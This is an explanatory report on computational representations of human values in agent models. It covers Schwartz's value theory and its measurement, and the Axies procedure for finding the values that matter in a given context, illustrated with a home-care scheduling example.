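# Computational representations of human values in agent models

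## What does it mean to represent a value inside an agent?

Computational representations of human values are the lists, formulas, rankings and graphs that a program uses to take account of what people care about, such as fairness, privacy or security, when it decides what to do. Much of the work comes from research on multiagent systems, in which several programs (and often people) act in a shared environment. The main motive for this research is the value alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for much longer about what values are. Computer scientists borrow from their work but need a representation that a program can compute with, and they have not settled on one.

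### Agents, states and actions

In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an agent is "an entity that perceives and acts", a definition wide enough to take in a robot, a company or a thermostat. Consider a program at a home-care agency that schedules carers' visits. One morning a patient's regular carer is running 24 minutes late. A substitute could be at the door on time, but she has never visited this patient, and to do the work she would have to read the patient's medical record. The program must choose between punctuality and the patient's privacy. (The case is invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.)

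A state describes the world at one moment: the time, where each carer is, which visits remain and who has read each record. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as sending the substitute or waiting for the regular carer. A transition is the step from one state to the next that follows an action. Because the world is not fully predictable, researchers usually assign probabilities to transitions. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the substitute hits bad traffic one morning in ten, sending her leads to an on-time visit with probability 0.9 and a late one with probability 0.1.

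### Values, goals, preferences, norms and rewards

A value is an abstract aim or standard that a person or group uses to judge actions and outcomes. Punctuality and privacy are the values in the example. Programmers also put several other things into agents that look like values but differ from them.

A goal is a state that the agent tries to bring about, such as "every patient has had a visit by noon". Once the agent reaches that state, the goal is complete. The psychologist Kurt Lewin, quoted in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), observed that fairness guides what people do as they pursue other things and is not a state they try to "reach". Privacy similarly guides the scheduler's choices, and it still applies after the day's visits are finished.

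A preference is a ranking of options. For example, a patient may prefer waiting for her regular carer to seeing a substitute. The ranking leaves out her reason, which may be that she wants to limit who sees her record or simply that she likes the regular carer. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) makes this omission its main criticism of preferences as a model of what people care about. Someone who puts career before relationships has the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.

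A norm is a rule that permits, requires or forbids an action under stated conditions. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example that doctors must not share a medical record with anyone but the patient without consent. This norm exists to protect privacy, but an agent can follow it and still protect privacy badly, for instance by showing a consenting patient's whole history to a carer who needs one page of it. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) treats a norm as something that changes the transitions between states of a world, so one can assess the norm by whether the changed world tends to move into states that are better according to a given value.

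A reward is a number that an agent receives for an action in a state and tries to accumulate over time. It can encode anything. For example, a programmer can penalize lateness with a reward of minus one per minute. The programmer can combine every concern into one reward or keep a separate reward for each value, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do.

The word "value" causes confusion because in economics and much of AI it means utility, the desirability of anything at all. Russell, in a passage Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, says he intends this technical sense, which runs "from pizza to paradise", and recommends the term "preferences" to avoid confusion. Research on value representation mostly keeps the everyday sense.

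A value system is a set of values together with their relative importance to one person or group. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) represents this as a finite set of values ordered from less to more important, with ties allowed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the same term for the ordering of options that results once an agent has weighed its values. Two patients can rank privacy and punctuality differently and still both choose to wait. They would then have different value systems in the first sense but, for that choice, the same one in the second.

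### Why write values down?

*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) calls an AI system value-aware if it identifies and understands a person's value system, abides by it, and explains behaviour in terms of it. Explanation is a common argument for representing values explicitly, because an agent that stores its values can cite them. For example, a scheduler that waits for the regular carer could report that it put the patient's privacy ahead of avoiding a 24-minute delay.

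People seem to like explanations that refer to their values. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked respondents to imagine that a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket home unprompted, and then to rank five explanations. These mixed beliefs (no bicycle was available), desires, and "valuings" (the bus is quickest, and speed matters most to you). Including a valuing multiplied the odds that respondents preferred an explanation by about eleven, while including a belief a little more than doubled them. The researchers tested only one scenario and recruited respondents through university lectures, e-mail and social media.

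In a later experiment, reported in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) analysed 104 people's responses to a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, both BDI agents, which choose actions from stored beliefs, desires and intentions. People who received explanations trusted the systems no more than people who received none. In two of six scenarios, those who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly. The explanations mixed all three elements, and Winikoff suspects that they were too long or too complex, so this is little evidence against citing values. But it suggests that the preference for value-based reasons measured in the bus survey may not lead to trust.

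The second argument is that people can read a written value, dispute it and change it. If patients object that the scheduler puts too much weight on punctuality, someone at the agency can find that weight and lower it. A neural network trained on past schedules has no separate weight for punctuality to find. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) says one advantage of stated rules is that they could be widely known and understood. Written values also let engineers look for conflicts at the design stage. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) wrote values as goals alongside a system's functional goals and turned both into requirements that software could check for such conflicts. They applied this method to a network of medical body sensors.

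Third, one value can apply to many tasks. Privacy affects who reads a record, what message a carer leaves on an answering machine, and whether the scheduler tells a neighbour when the patient will be out. A rule about records covers only the first. Similarly, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told Fortune (2026) that it teaches its models why they should act in certain ways because they need broad principles that they can generalise to novel situations. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes the most ambitious version of this hope, that a system with our values would act acceptably even where nobody could predict its actions, and points out that this assumes we can align the system with those values in the first place.

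This third argument is in tension with the second. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 generally favours values and judgment over strict rules, but acknowledges that judgment is less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate. Edelman and colleagues show how much a value's name can leave open. If a system is told to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, helping might mean supplying the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. A written value carries over to new tasks only to the extent that something besides its name specifies its meaning.

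### The case for learning from behaviour instead

Russell is the best-known opponent of building values into agents. In the passage that Gardels reprints, he calls "putting in values" the mistake to avoid, because values are so difficult to get right and errors could be catastrophic. People also cannot necessarily articulate their values. He proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as evidence of them. In the simplest formal models, this uncertainty leaves the machine with no incentive to stop people from switching it off.

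A more modest version of the view appears in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which describes methods that need only examples of good conduct, on the principle that we know it when we see it. The care agency could give the program five years of an experienced dispatcher's schedules and have it imitate her. She may handle privacy very well without being able to define it. Writing values down also has weaknesses. Tzeng and Dignum point out that rules need a condition for every circumstance, and that utility functions must anticipate every exception and combination. Some systems need no values at all, and Tzeng and Dignum give the robot vacuum cleaner as an example.

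Imitating behaviour doesn't reliably capture the reasons for it, because different reasons can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the dispatcher never sent a substitute to this patient. Her schedules fit a concern for privacy, but they fit the patient's fondness for the regular carer or the substitutes' higher wages just as well. These explanations imply different choices when an expensive substitute who has already read the record is available. Privacy then gives no reason to wait for the regular carer, but the patient's fondness and the higher wages still do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, because many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

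*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a different objection, that observation alone cannot yield genuine ethical principles. If the dispatcher was careless with records, a faithful imitator will be too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that much of the data is already about values, because annotators who compare a language model's answers for training mostly apply standards such as harmlessness and give little weight to their own wishes as users.

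Russell's argument seems right about fixed, hand-written objectives, but it is much weaker against explicit values in general, because a machine can learn them and remain uncertain about them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with only a list of value names and learn the rest from experts' comparisons and agents' observed choices. Russell wants machines to learn a predictive model of each person's preferences, which also represents what people care about. The remaining dispute is whether the model should keep values such as privacy and punctuality separate, under their own names, or merge them into one score. A merged score is fine for a vacuum cleaner, but a care agency probably needs separate values because its patients will complain about privacy by name.

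### Four questions for any representation

A representation that is to drive decisions has to answer four questions:

1. Which values does the agent consider?
2. What does each value mean in terms the agent can observe?
3. How much does each value count?
4. How do the values combine into a decision?

In one complete set of answers, the scheduler considers punctuality and privacy. It scores punctuality as minus the hours of lateness and privacy as minus the number of people who newly read the record, and gives punctuality twice the weight. It then multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and takes the option with the higher total. Waiting for the regular carer scores 2 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0 = −0.8. Sending the substitute, if she arrives on time, scores 2 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = −1. The scheduler therefore waits, even though punctuality has double the weight.

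If only the answer to the last question changes, so that the agent compares options on the most important value first and uses the other value only to break a tie, it sends the substitute. It also sends the substitute if it keeps the weighted sum but records lateness in minutes instead of hours, because waiting then scores −48 and sending the substitute scores −1. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make both points with a driver choosing between two routes, and warn that the result depends on the units in which each value is scored. The statement "punctuality is twice as important as privacy" is therefore incomplete without a description of how the agent measures each value.

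Many representations address only some of the four questions. Osman says that AI research has usually specified values with labels such as "fairness", without formally defining them.

| What the scheduler stores | Which values? | What does each mean? | How much does each count? | How do they combine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The names "punctuality" and "privacy" | Answered | Open | Open | Open |
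| The same names, with privacy ranked higher | Answered | Open | Order only | Open |
| A norm: no new reader of a record without consent | Privacy only, and unnamed | One condition | Open | The norm overrides everything else |
| One reward function learned from past schedules | Open | Open | Open | Answered |
| A score and a weight for each value, and a sum | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |

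The learned reward function picks an option every morning but provides no reason for the choice, while the list of names provides possible reasons but no way to pick an option. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* offers one partial answer. It labels some transitions as promoting or demoting a value, but doesn't specify by how much. Sending the substitute, for example, would be labelled as demoting privacy.

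The rest of the report follows the order of these four questions. It starts with which values to include. The usual starting point is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, and the alternative is to find the values that matter in one context. The report then covers methods for inferring a person's priorities from their choices and words, grounding (the link from a value's name to something a program can observe), and the choice between orderings, utilities, goals and constraints for making decisions. Ontologies, social simulations and language models come next, because each raises all four questions. We can ask only after that whether the importance of a value is just a rank or a quantity with meaningful distances, and whether an alignment score can be based on it.

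## What does Schwartz's theory give agent designers, and what does it leave out?

A designer who must decide which values an agent considers can start from a list that psychologists have already tested, usually Shalom Schwartz's. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of how researchers measure personality in different countries, found 34 articles that used his theory, more than for any other model of values. Schwartz meant it as a theory of human motivation and it doesn't address software, so designers have to work out how much of it applies to agents.

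### The ten values and the later nineteen

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz lists five features of values on which earlier theorists largely agreed. Values are beliefs tied to emotion. They concern desirable goals, apply across situations, and serve as standards for judging actions and people, and each person ranks them by importance. Unlike values, norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions or objects, and people do not rank them. Schwartz calls values goals, meaning ongoing aims such as safety that nobody ever completes.

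Schwartz distinguishes values by the motivation behind them. He derives ten values from three universal requirements: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from coordination and group survival, because both suffer if people don't restrain impulses that would hurt others. Since everyone faces these requirements, he expects people in all cultures to recognise the values.

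| Broader group | Basic value | What it aims at | Later subdivision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | None |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | None |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | None |
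| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | None |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
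| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) introduced the subdivisions and added humility and face (protecting one's public image), for a total of nineteen values. The narrower values can matter for prediction. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that the paper cites, people who valued the security of society were much more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, while valuing personal security made no difference, a distinction that a single security score would have blurred.

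*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes values as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many or as few categories as they find useful. A designer can therefore choose four, ten or nineteen categories, depending on how fine the agent's distinctions need to be.

### The circle

The continuum forms a circle: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, and back to power. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, someone who seeks personal success often gains authority too, so achievement sits beside power. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when a taste for novelty undermines old customs. Schwartz (2022) regards conflicts such as power against universalism, or tradition against hedonism, as near-universal.

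The evidence for this arrangement comes from correlations across people. Researchers ask a sample of people to rate many values, calculate how strongly each pair of ratings correlates, and then use multidimensional scaling to draw a map that places strongly correlated values close together. The map is roughly circular. When power and achievement appear side by side on it, people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too.

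Schwartz's value circle may hold across people without holding within each person. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017) tested this in *Does the value circle exist within persons or only across persons?* by placing individuals and values on the same map, according to how highly each person rated each value. They found the circle in every sample, and most individuals fitted it well. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) adds evidence from four longitudinal studies that when a person's values shift, conflicting values tend to move in opposite directions and compatible ones in the same direction.

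However, designers should not read distances off the diagram. Schwartz and colleagues warn that the values may be unevenly spaced, so the value drawn directly opposite another may not be the one that conflicts with it most.

### How the surveys produce a score

The Schwartz Value Survey consists of 56 or 57 terms, each with a short gloss, such as "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)". Respondents rate each term as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) through 3 (important) and 0 (not important) to −1 (opposed to my values). The scale is mostly positive because people in pretests treated most values as at least mildly important. The score for a broad value, such as hedonism (three terms) or universalism (eight terms), is the average rating of its terms.

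Many people find it hard to rate abstract nouns, so Schwartz also developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two. For example, a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things represents power. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and researchers infer their values from the answers. The original has 40 portraits. The European Social Survey, which questions representative samples across Europe, has used a 21-item version, and a 57-item version measures all nineteen values.

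Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings, which is called centring. Suppose one patient of the home-care agency rates security 6 and averages 5 across all values, while another rates security 4 and averages 3. After centring, both score +1 on security. Schwartz usually prefers these relative scores because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values.

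Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined the effects of this correction in six samples. Without it, between 76% and 100% of the correlations between values were positive. Even values on opposite sides of the circle often rise together, because people who care about one thing tend to care about others. Centring makes each person's scores add up to zero, which forces some correlations to be negative. The circle emerged with or without centring, but the values' correlations with other variables changed. Among 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, the correlation between the importance of security and a sense of direction in life was 0.07 with raw ratings and −0.08 with centred ones.

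Borg and Bardi suggest that a person's average rating partly measures how far values guide that person at all, and they leave open whether to remove it. A designer who stores only centred scores has decided that the two patients above are alike. That is reasonable if the agent only has to rank values for each patient separately. It is less so if the agent must decide whose concern for security should prevail. (Averaging the ratings in the first place assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, which is a question for a later section.)

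### How well the list holds up across countries

Schwartz reports evidence for the circular structure from 67 nations. He concedes that nobody can prove the list complete, but researchers in 18 countries looked for gaps by adding locally important items that seemed to be missing. Each added item correlated as expected with one of the ten existing values, and no eleventh value appeared. The study that introduced the nineteen values covered 6,059 people in ten countries, almost two thirds of them students. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later tested the 57-item questionnaire on 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured the nineteen values consistently (*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*).

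The boundaries between values are less reliable than the overall circle. Schwartz reports that all ten values formed distinct regions on the map in 30% of samples for the original survey, 44% for the 40 portraits, 79% for the European version and 80% for the newest questionnaire. In most of the remaining samples, only one or two neighbouring pairs merged. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, studies using confirmatory factor analysis, a stricter test of whether items group as intended, could separate only seven values in the European data. Those studies also found that equal scores in two countries may not reflect equal importance, so comparing national averages may not be meaningful.

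### How weakly values predict single actions

In a laboratory game that Schwartz describes, 90 participants in Israel each divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. The cooperative option cost a participant the equivalent of 20 cents and gave the other person 80 cents. Cooperation correlated at 0.38 with benevolence and at −0.37 with power. These were the strongest correlations among the ten values, but a correlation of 0.38 means that benevolence accounts for only about 14% of the variation in who cooperated.

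Considering the two values together made cooperation much easier to predict. Of the participants who rated benevolence above the median and power below it, 87% cooperated. In the other three groups, including people who rated both values highly, between 35% and 43% did. Caring about others apparently did little to increase cooperation unless a person also cared little about power. An agent therefore needs information about the value an action harms as much as about the value it promotes.

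Results outside the laboratory are similar in size. Among 2,849 voters around Rome in 2001, voting for the centre-right rather than the centre-left correlated at 0.20 with security and −0.28 with universalism. Age, income, education and gender each correlated with the vote more weakly, at less than 0.08, and values explained almost three times as much of the variance as the five standard personality traits.

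How closely values relate to behaviour depends on the value. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found strong relations between stimulation and tradition and the everyday behaviours that express them, but only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. This is unfortunate for a care agency, which would probably most like to infer security and benevolence from its patients' and carers' behaviour. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that values relate more closely to self-reported behaviour among people who consider those values very important. *Personal Values and Behavior*, a review of cross-cultural research, reports that culture also makes a difference, because people in some cultures rely less on their internal attributes to guide what they do.

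An agent built to predict or imitate people, as in a social simulation, will miss most of what drives any single act if it models only their values. Weak prediction is a smaller problem for an agent whose job is to respect those values. A patient who values privacy may still let a stranger read her record because she is in pain, but that doesn't justify the scheduler ignoring her privacy the next day.

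### What designers can borrow

The vocabulary is the simplest part of Schwartz's theory to borrow. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, used it to sort the values in 411 papers on aligning AI with people. They had found that researchers used different names for the same value, such as "capability" and "competence", or studied a value through its opposite, such as fairness through bias. With a common list, they could see which values none of the papers had examined, including loyalty and protection of the environment. A general list is a useful checklist even for a designer who ends up using only two or three of its entries.

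The circle adds expectations about which values will conflict. A designer who gives an agent both tradition and stimulation as values should plan for clashes between them, but can worry less about clashes between tradition and conformity. The circle can also help fill in missing data. If a survey shows that a behaviour correlates most with universalism and least with security, the theory implies that its correlations with the other values should fall steadily around the circle from universalism to security. Schwartz treats departures from this pattern as a sign that something else is influencing the behaviour.

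Finally, designers can use a large stock of survey data to set an agent's initial priorities. In about 35,000 responses from 20 countries, for example, age correlated at 0.33 with tradition and at −0.37 with stimulation, so someone simulating a town could make its older residents more traditional on average. These correlations describe groups, and the priorities measured for one respondent are much noisier because the 21-item version has only about two questions for each value. Its average reliability, a measure of how closely answers to the questions on one value agree, is only 0.57 out of 1.

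From its twelfth round, in 2025–26, the European Social Survey has replaced the 21 items of its Human Values Scale with 20 shorter, gender-neutral ones. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, warn that researchers cannot directly compare the new scores with the old. They expect the relative importance of values to remain largely stable, but had no data to check this. Someone who fits a simulation to both old and new scores could mistake the change of questionnaire for a change in people's values.

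### What designers have to supply

Designers have to answer four questions to represent values in an agent. Schwartz's theory deals well with the first, which values to consider. Surveys based on the theory partly answer the third, how much each value counts, but the second and fourth remain open.

Schwartz's theory doesn't connect values to states or actions. Schwartz defines security as safety, harmony and stability. A person can usually tell whether a situation is safe, but a designer has to specify which variables a program should check and which readings count as safe. The questionnaires don't provide this, since they measure how much security matters to people and not what it consists of.

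Schwartz also says that the probability of an action depends on the relative priority of the values it promotes and harms, but gives no formula for combining them. A designer could use the survey scores as weights in a sum, or only to decide which value to consult first. Both methods are compatible with the theory, but they can lead to opposite actions, as in the scheduler's choice on the morning the carer was late.

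The breadth of the values is also a problem, as the scheduler shows. Shen and colleagues file privacy under self-direction. Punctuality has no obvious place, though the dependability part of benevolence is perhaps closest. Only universalism separates self-direction from benevolence on the circle, so a designer would expect them to conflict rarely. Yet the scheduler cannot be punctual and protect the patient's privacy on that morning. The conflict arises from the traffic and the substitute's never having seen the record, neither of which a theory of motivation covers. Filing privacy under self-direction is also doubtful. One patient may guard her record because she wants to control her own affairs, another because she fears humiliation (face) or burglary (personal security), and each reason puts privacy at a different point on the circle.

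Another example is health, which is not among the nineteen values, although a care agency would surely want it. The original survey includes an item on health and counts it towards security, but Schwartz and colleagues found that this item was far from security on the map in 45% of 255 samples. They suspect that health is a separate value whose meaning varies a good deal between cultures.

Schwartz keeps contexts out of his questionnaires because he defines basic values as applying everywhere. He acknowledges that people's priorities in one situation can differ from their general ones. For example, a patient who loves novelty may not want it from her carers. He says that researchers can change the instructions to ask about work or family. A similar problem arose when Sommer and colleagues tested the new European items in interviews. Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as they were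 before the war or as they were now, and the team added the word "now" to the introduction. Adjusting the instructions may produce better weights for a given setting, but the agent would still have only the same ten or nineteen values to weight. The next section describes an experiment that compares Schwartz's values with lists drawn up for one context.

### Would another general list do better?

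Schwartz's main predecessor is Milton Rokeach, whose 1973 list has 36 values. Half are end states, such as a world at peace, and half are ways of behaving, such as being honest. These are more specific than Schwartz's values, which can make them easier to apply. But Rokeach doubted that anyone could reduce them to a smaller set of factors, so a designer gets 36 separate items and no expectations about which of them conflict. Schwartz's first survey still listed end states and ways of behaving separately, but he concluded from his research that the distinction has no substantive importance.

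Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and others, covers fewer values than Schwartz's theory. It explains moral judgments through a few intuitive concerns, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. This may suit a program that has to predict what people will condemn. But it leaves out ambition, pleasure and excitement, which people value without thinking them moral. A travel-planning agent could hardly do without those. The review of personality measures found ten articles that used Moral Foundations Theory.

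A more recent alternative is Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory, which *Psychology and Value* discusses alongside Rokeach and Schwartz. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* measured Gouveia's six types of value with three questions each, the same number that Schwartz's newest questionnaire uses for each of its nineteen values. Reliabilities ranged from 0.56 to 0.69 for Gouveia's types and from 0.59 to 0.87 for Schwartz's values. None of these theories defines values in terms of observable states, so a designer who switches from one to another gets different names and supporting data but still has most of the same work to do.

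### Adding values for AI systems

Some researchers argue for a more basic objection, that psychologists drew up their lists to describe people, while AI systems raise concerns of their own. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) built a separate taxonomy from journals in philosophy, ethics and the study of technology, and used it to label 6,501 examples from a dataset for training language models to give answers that people prefer. Two categories, information seeking and wisdom or knowledge, accounted for 68% of the examples, while justice and rights accounted for 3%. Neither of the two large categories corresponds to one of Schwartz's ten values. His survey places curiosity under self-direction and wisdom under universalism, so his list would have spread much of this dataset across different values.

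The result is weaker evidence for new values than it looks, because "information seeking" describes what a user is doing in a conversation more than what the user cares about. Someone who asks which medicines are safe to combine is seeking information, but presumably values security.

Shen and colleagues agree that a theory developed without AI in mind may overlook something, but they respond by extending it. They kept the four broader groups and added a fifth, "Desired Values for AI Tools", which contains usability and human-likeness. Accessibility, convenience and adaptability come under usability, and transparency and autonomy under human-likeness. The extended taxonomy has 69 values in 12 types. Extending the theory preserves the common vocabulary and addresses the complaint that the list leaves out what people want from a tool.

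The evidence for Schwartz's original values does not extend to the additions. Schwartz derived his values from universal human needs and located them on the circle using ratings from many thousands of people. Shen and colleagues derived theirs from the research literature, so nobody knows whether people who prize usability tend to care less about tradition, for example. Some of the placements are also hard to defend. It is strange to count transparency as resembling a human, and a program's accuracy appears under achievement, which Schwartz defines as personal success. An accurate program isn't pursuing success, and people's reasons for wanting it to be accurate could involve almost any value on the circle.

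An agency can add "punctuality" and "privacy" to Schwartz's list in the same way, and probably should. It would then have to ask its patients what each word means to them and how much it matters, because the standard scores cover only Schwartz's ten or nineteen values.

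## How are the values that matter in one context found?

Value identification is the task of finding out which values matter in a context, before asking how people rank them. A care agency that asks its patients only how much punctuality and privacy matter to them could miss that some care more about seeing the same carer every week, or about not being rushed.

*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) produces a list of context-specific values. Each value must apply in the context, and its definition must fit the context. For example, privacy applies to sharing information on social media, while physical health probably doesn't. The relevant definition of privacy there is control over who collects and spreads one's information, rather than solitude.

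Values specific to a context may also be easier to discuss than general ones. In *What values should an agent align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) conjecture that people in a consultation on green energy find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction. They also expect policy-makers to learn more from the answer.

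### Three steps of value inference

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) treats identification as the first of three steps in value inference. Estimation then determines how each person prioritises the identified values, and aggregation combines these individual value systems into one for the whole group. For the care agency, identification might add continuity of care to punctuality and privacy, estimation might show that one patient puts continuity first, and aggregation would produce the weights that the scheduler uses for everyone. All three steps use what people do and the reasons they give for it, because direct questions about values often get hypothetical answers and actions alone can leave the motive unclear.

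Aggregating people's values involves an ethical choice. A utilitarian rule picks the value system closest to the majority, while an egalitarian rule minimises the distance to whoever disagrees most. The egalitarian rule protects minorities, but a single person who misreports their values can change its result considerably. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates separate value systems for different groups instead of a single compromise.

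A mistake in the list of values carries through to the later steps. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* gives the example of a woman called Amber, whose estimated value system differs noticeably from society's. The software may have misinterpreted her behaviour, or she may dispute the aggregated value system. The list may also omit something she cares about, in which case more data on how she ranks the listed values won't help. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) represents each participant in a policy consultation by weights on five values and a table of ones and zeros marking which values are relevant to each of six policy options. A concern outside the five values has no weight or column, so agreements computed from this data can't reflect it.

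Value inference doesn't define values in terms an agent can observe. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies* treats that as a separate problem, value learning, which is the task of learning from examples how well a decision satisfies a value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues don't cover how to identify values, because they start from a list that somebody else has already made.

*EAVIT* (2025) uses the term "value identification" differently, to mean labelling a text with values from a list that already exists, whereas Liscio and colleagues set out to find the list.

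### How Axies works

In a procedure called Axies, a few people read opinions about a topic and write down the values behind them, while software chooses what they read next. Working from particular comments makes the task more concrete, which helps because most people find it hard to think about values in the abstract.

The procedure starts with a corpus of opinions. Liscio and colleagues took theirs from participatory value evaluations, online surveys in which citizens recommend a set of policies to their government. As *How to build a campfire?* (2026) explains, the aim is to put respondents in a policy-maker's position, with realistic options, targets and limited funds. Respondents can also explain their choices, and each explanation becomes one opinion in the corpus. One Dutch respondent who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors during the Covid-19 pandemic wrote that loneliness and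 isolation killed more people than the virus. A reader can infer that the respondent values mental health, though the comment doesn't mention it.

The software converts each opinion into a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It also creates an embedding for each value by adding the embeddings of the value's name and keywords and scaling the sum to length one. It then uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, to measure how far apart two opinions are, or how far an opinion is from a value.

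The next opinion an annotator sees is the one farthest from everything covered so far. For every unread opinion *o*, the software stores a number d(*o*), which starts at infinity. After an annotator reads an opinion, the software updates each number to

d(*o*) = min{ d(*o*), distance from *o* to the opinion just read, distance from *o* to each value just added }

and then picks the opinion with the largest d(*o*), breaking ties at random. The opinions already read are those of the whole group, which reduces overlap between annotators, but the values are each annotator's own.

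Suppose the care agency applied this to its patients' comments, and the annotator first read a complaint about a late carer and added the value "punctuality". A second complaint about lateness is 0.2 from the first and 0.1 from the new value, so its d is 0.1. A comment about strangers reading medical records is 0.8 from the first complaint and 0.7 from the value, so its d is 0.7. The annotator therefore reads the comment about medical records next, and may never see the second complaint about lateness.

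This rule saves a lot of reading, but it favours unusual opinions over typical ones. A concern that one patient in a thousand mentions can make the list as easily as one that nearly everybody shares, so a value's presence on the list doesn't show that many people hold it. The rule presumably also picks out odd or garbled comments, since these are far from everything else.

During this exploration phase, each annotator works alone. After reading each opinion, they can add a value with a name and keywords, revise an existing value or move on. The software suggests five keywords for each new name and can fetch opinions close to a value that needs refining. Annotators decide when to stop, using a chart that shows whether recent opinions have led to changes.

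The group then meets to consolidate the lists. The software pools all the values and presents the most similar pair, because similar values are the most likely to be duplicates. The annotators who wrote the two values explain them, and the group merges them, rewords them to make the difference clearer, or leaves them unchanged. The group repeats this until nobody thinks the list needs more work. It then checks each value against Schwartz's features of values, except the requirement that values apply across contexts, and writes a defining goal describing what someone who holds the value wants. One group gave "mental health" the keywords loneliness, quality of life and stress, and the defining goal of protecting and improving one's emotional and psychological well-being.

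### Two groups, the same opinions

In the 2022 study, two groups of three annotators each applied Axies to two corpora. One had 59,461 opinions on lifting Covid-19 measures in the Netherlands, and the other had 3,221 on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The annotators were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on values. They read machine translations because not all were fluent in Dutch. Exploration took a little over an hour on average and consolidation just under two hours.

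| Context | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 measures | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being | Acceptance of misbehavior, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
| Energy policy | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organizational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

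A policy-maker could hardly get some entries, such as landscape preservation, from a general list of values. Others are doubtful as values. Inevitability is hard to see as a goal, and feasibility seems more like a condition on policies than a reason to want them.

To test whether different annotators would produce consistent lists, Liscio and colleagues took 100 random opinions from each corpus and had three crowd workers label each opinion with values from each list. A value from one list probably means something similar to a value from the other if workers applied both to the same opinions. They measured this overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of opinions that received both labels divided by the number that received at least one.

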